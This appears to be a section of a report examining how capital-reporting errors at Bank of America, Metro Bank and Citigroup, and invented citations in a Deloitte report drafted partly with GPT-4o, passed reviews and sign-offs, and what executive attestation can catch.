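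Bank of America's data overstated its capital. When the bank bought Merrill Lynch in 2009, it took over Merrill's structured notes, a type of debt whose repayment depends on a market price. The bank carried these notes at market value, and capital rules let it ignore some of the resulting paper losses. Once it repaid a note, the loss became real and the bank had to deduct it from capital. It didn't deduct these losses, and the overstatement grew as more notes matured.

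The effect on the ratios was small. In *Fed Requires Bank of America to Resubmit Capital Plan*, Safane (2014) put the correction at 0.05 percentage points for the CET1 ratio and 0.21 points for the tier 1 ratio, a slightly broader measure.

The chief executive and the CFO had certified several years of accounts that contained the error. The Federal Reserve's stress test also missed it, and could hardly have caught it, because the test starts from the capital the bank reports.

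Bank of America (2014) told investors that it had discovered the incorrect adjustment itself, after its earnings release of 16 April. The certified quarterly report was due within weeks, so its staff may have found the mistake during checks for that report.

On 28 April the Federal Reserve (2014) told Bank of America to submit a new plan and suspend its planned increases in payouts. The bank's shares fell 4%, according to CBS News' *Bank of America resubmits capital plan to Fed* (2014). An outside firm reviewed the calculations, and the changes the bank announced in May lowered its reported ratios by less than a further 0.01 points. The Federal Reserve had also demanded a review of the bank's capital reporting, according to HousingWire's *Fed gives BofA capital plan the green light* (2014). In August it let the new plan go ahead, without the $4bn buyback. The SEC then fined the bank $7.65m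 for poor records and controls, but did not fine any officer.

The delayed payouts cost the bank's shareholders far more than the fine did. The bank's submission may have been one of the inaccurate ones the Federal Reserve had in mind when it revived the attestation in 2015. But an attestation probably would not have stopped this error, because the CFO had already certified accounts that contained it and would presumably have signed the stress-test data in the same good faith.

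### Metro Bank's risk weights, 2018–19

On 24 October 2018 Metro Bank, then the seventh-largest bank in the UK, told investors it had £7,398m of risk-weighted assets and a CET1 ratio of 15.7%. Craig Donaldson, the chief executive, and David Arden, the CFO, sat on the board that approved the statement. Neither signed a certificate, but stock-market rules required the bank to take reasonable care that the statement wasn't misleading. Both officers later challenged their fines, and the Upper Tribunal's judgment, *Donaldson and Arden v FCA* (2025), describes in unusual detail what each person knew and when.

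The bank had applied a risk weight of 50% to about £1.3bn of business loans secured on commercial property. EU rules allowed that weight, but the PRA had used its power to require 100% in the UK unless a bank met a test based on past losses. After a discount for lending to small firms, the right weight added £574m to risk-weighted assets. The CET1 ratio was therefore

1,164 ÷ (7,398 + 574) = 14.6%,

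where £1,164m is the bank's CET1 capital. That was still well above its minimum of 9.7%.

Internal auditors had examined these loans in 2017 at the PRA's request. They found wrong risk weights on another group of property loans, but described the treatment of these ones as prudent and suggested that management reconsider whether it needed to be so careful. They had checked the bank against the European rule and missed the British one.

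KPMG and the bank's staff found the mistake incidentally in May 2018, while the firm was helping the bank classify loans for a future application to use its own capital models. In July a capital specialist at the PRA raised the same problem with the bank's supervisor. One of the bank's credit-risk managers wrote to the chief risk officer that they needed to "come clean". By early September both Donaldson and Arden had received an estimate of the mistake's effect.

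The error had already been detected before the October statement. In September, the PRA had told the bank that its CFO would have to attest to the accuracy of its regulatory reporting, and the bank was hiring Deloitte to help him prepare. Meanwhile, the PRA let the bank file its next return without the correction. The bank then gave investors the same uncorrected figure, with no warning attached.

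The audit committee took the draft statement as read. Staff had prepared it on the same basis as in previous quarters, as stated in one of the committee's papers. That afternoon the chief risk officer told the board that risk-weighted assets might rise by about £600m, but the tribunal found that the directors did not discuss this in connection with the statement they were approving. Arden accepted that nobody had considered adding a qualification.

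Eight days after the statement, Deloitte reported "currently no firm grounds for providing attestation". It found control gaps at every stage and noted that staff supplying the data did not have to attest to its quality. The next day, an investor on a conference call asked why the average risk weight on commercial property seemed low. He had calculated it from the bank's published figures. Arden replied that he didn't have the details to hand.

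The bank published a correction of about £900m in January 2019, which also covered some buy-to-let loans. Its shares fell 39% in a day. The PRA fined the bank £5.4m in 2021, and the FCA fined it £10m in 2022. The FCA also decided to fine Donaldson £223,100 and Arden £134,600 for being "knowingly concerned" in the breach. In June 2025 the tribunal agreed that they were, but cut both fines by a quarter because they had co-operated and helped to repair the damage. The FCA issued notices that July with the final amounts, £167,325 and £100,950 (*Upper Tribunal ruling in the case of Craig Donaldson and David Arden*, 2025).

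Those fines came nearly seven years after the statement and equalled 15% of what each man earned from the bank in the period the FCA counted. The FCA treated the men as negligent and did not accuse them of dishonesty. The damage to their careers was probably a heavier penalty, since neither had found another permanent post.

Of these cases, Metro Bank also provides the best evidence that asking for a signature can help. The 2017 auditors checked whether the returns followed the rules, and got one of the rules wrong. Deloitte's job was to help the CFO get to where he could sign, and within two weeks it had concluded that the bank could not support a signature. But the PRA wanted the attestation for its own returns, and nobody had to sign anything similar for investors, who received the wrong number.

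### Citigroup's capital and data problems, 2019–26

In November 2026 Reuters reported that Citigroup had understated a London trading subsidiary's risk-weighted assets by about $35bn (carried by The Business Times as *Citi underestimated risky assets by US$35 billion after incorrectly recording trades*). Citi has not named anyone who signed off on the figure. Under the UK's senior managers regime, someone at the subsidiary should have been responsible for its regulatory reporting.

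Unnamed sources told Reuters that the subsidiary had used an internal capital model for trades that regulators had not approved it for. When the bank switched those trades to the standard method, risk-weighted assets jumped. The model may have worked well for the trades it was approved for. A validator who tested only its mathematics would have had no reason to object, because the mistake was using it for the other trades.

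Little is public about the reviews that the figure passed, but Citi had more reason than most banks to check its reports closely. In 2019 the PRA had fined its British operations £43.9m over capital and liquidity returns that were wrong for four years. The returns contained six material errors, according to Euro2day's *Πρόστιμο-ρεκόρ $56,3 εκατ. στη Citi από την Τράπεζα της Αγγλίας*, a Greek report based on the Financial Times. In 2020 American regulators fined the bank $400m and formally ordered it to fix its data and risk management.

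An employee found the new error, according to *Ошибка в расчетах Citigroup привела к занижению активов на $35 млрд*, an article on the Russian regional site Mosregtoday that relays Wall Street Journal reporting. The article also says that Citi put about $3bn into the subsidiary over the summer and that at least two managing directors who oversaw controls on financial reporting have left. Mosregtoday is a weak source, but the $3bn is plausible because an 8% capital requirement on $35bn would be $2.8bn. Citi confirmed that it had found and fixed a capital modelling issue and added capital, and said the subsidiary had stayed above its regulatory minimums throughout.

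The 2020 orders are still in force. Regulators fined Citi another $136m in 2024 for slow progress, mostly on data, and the OCC also required the bank to show that it was devoting enough resources to the work. The OCC withdrew that requirement in December 2025 (Citi, 2025). Bautzer and Anand reported in October 2026, in *Citi souhaite résoudre rapidement ses contraintes réglementaires aux États-Unis*, that the chief executive, Jane Fraser, said the required work was about 90% complete. The London error will not help the bank finish its overhaul, on which it spent $3.3bn in 2025. It hoped to send regulators its final audit by early 2027.

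Over the summer, Citi's internal auditors found a problem in a version of the bank's work on tracing totals back to their source, and rejected it before the bank could submit it. The public knows about this only because an unnamed person told Reuters.

The orders also stemmed partly from a failed sign-off, Banking Dive notes. In August 2020, Citi accidentally paid $900m to creditors of the cosmetics company Revlon, when it had meant to pay only about $8m in interest. Staff had to change three software settings to keep the loan principal inside the bank. All three people required to approve the payment did so, each believing that changing one setting was enough, so the second and third approvals added no protection.

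### Deloitte's report for the Australian government, 2025

In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a Deloitte review of a computer system that automates penalties for welfare claimants who miss their obligations. The review cost the department about A$440,000. It carried Deloitte's name, which is a consultancy report's closest equivalent to an officer's signature.

A Deloitte report for a government department cited academic works that do not exist and quoted a passage that does not appear in the court judgment it cited. Deloitte missed these errors in its own review, and the department accepted the report. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, found them after publication. He noticed that the report cited a book his colleague had never written.

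Deloitte issued a corrected version in October, in which it disclosed for the first time that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o for part of the work. It also agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

The comparison works well for the written explanation that a bank sends with its stress test, because a language model could invent a source there too. It works much less well for the projections, because nobody can look them up as Rudge could look up a book. The legal position also differs, because Deloitte had not signed a statement backed by criminal law.

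The biggest difference may be who can read the document. Rudge, who knew the field, found the invented book because the government had put the report online. Someone with similar expertise would see an FR Y-14A only if they worked for the bank or its supervisor.

### Which errors got through?

| Case | Error | What it passed | Who found it | Had anyone certified the wrong figure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
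| JPMorgan | Formula that halved market changes | Independent model review, risk committee | Bank staff, after the bank dropped the model | No |
| Bank of America | Losses on repaid notes left out of capital | Several years of accounts, the Federal Reserve's stress test | Bank staff | Yes, in the accounts; not in the stress-test data |
| Metro Bank | 50% risk weight where the rule was 100% | Internal audit | KPMG and bank staff on another project; a PRA specialist | No; the PRA then asked the CFO to attest |
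| Citigroup | Capital model used without approval | Not public | Reportedly an employee | Not public |
| Deloitte | Invented sources | The firm's review, the client's acceptance | An outside academic | No, but it carried the firm's name |

Repeated errors are hard to see because reviewers often start by comparing a figure with last quarter's and asking what changed. At Metro Bank and Bank of America the method had not changed, so a wrong figure could look reassuringly stable. In such cases, it works better to check the figure against the current rulebook rather than the bank's own procedures. Generative AI could make that check cheaper, provided staff don't just have it update last year's file.

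In the four banking cases, the error made the bank look safer than it was. This may be because staff look for a mistake when a number is unexpectedly bad and relax when it is good. When Donaldson saw the estimate for Metro Bank, he asked how the bank could minimise or offset the effect. That was a natural reaction, but a poor way to find out whether other figures were too low. The pattern may also reflect which cases become public, because regulators have little reason to fine a bank for holding too much capital.

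JPMorgan's model reviewers and Metro Bank's internal auditors were formally independent of the people whose work they checked, but both groups missed the errors in it. KPMG found Metro Bank's error because it had to work out the correct weight for each kind of loan from scratch, whereas the auditors only had to approve a return.

No signature caught any of these errors by itself, but the American banks had corrected theirs by the time they filed certified reports. JPMorgan published a VaR of $67m in an uncertified release on 13 April 2012. It had returned to the old model's figure of $129m by 10 May, when it filed the quarterly report that its officers certified. Bank of America corrected its ratios within two weeks of its own uncertified release. Metro Bank, which had no certified quarterly report to prepare, took three months to make its correction. Preparing a document that someone must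 sign may give staff a second look at the numbers, but certification may also have had nothing to do with these corrections. JPMorgan's losses were mounting daily, which would have made anyone look again.

### The cases that nobody sees

Published cases are a skewed sample of banking errors. Banks submit stress tests in confidence, and outsiders don't hear about mistakes caught before the filing date. Regulators may also settle later corrections privately. A case usually becomes public only if the bank has to tell investors, a regulator imposes a fine, or someone talks to a journalist.

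Suppose two banks each make 100 material errors.

| | Careful bank | Careless bank |
|---|---|---|
| Caught before filing | 80 | 20 |
| Found later and fixed in private | 12 | 60 |
| Never found | 5 | 17 |
| Made public | 3 | 3 |

Outsiders see three failures at each bank but can't tell them apart. The four banking cases therefore show how review can fail, but not how often it does.

These cases also provide little evidence about long forecasts. Bank of America, Metro Bank and Citigroup got figures about their current position wrong. JPMorgan's VaR was a forecast, but it covered only one day ahead. A bad nine-quarter projection may never lead to a case like these.

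Because of the same secrecy, public sources can't establish whether a bank has already signed an AI-generated forecast that proved wrong. Even a bank that publishes a correction might attribute the error to a "modelling issue" or a "data error" without mentioning the software. Banks whose CFOs attest to the FR Y-14 already have to report material errors, so the Federal Reserve could narrow this gap by publishing a yearly count of them, broken down by type of error, who found it, and whether an AI tool produced the figure. Because there are only eight such banks, it might have to combine several years of data to keep them anonymous.
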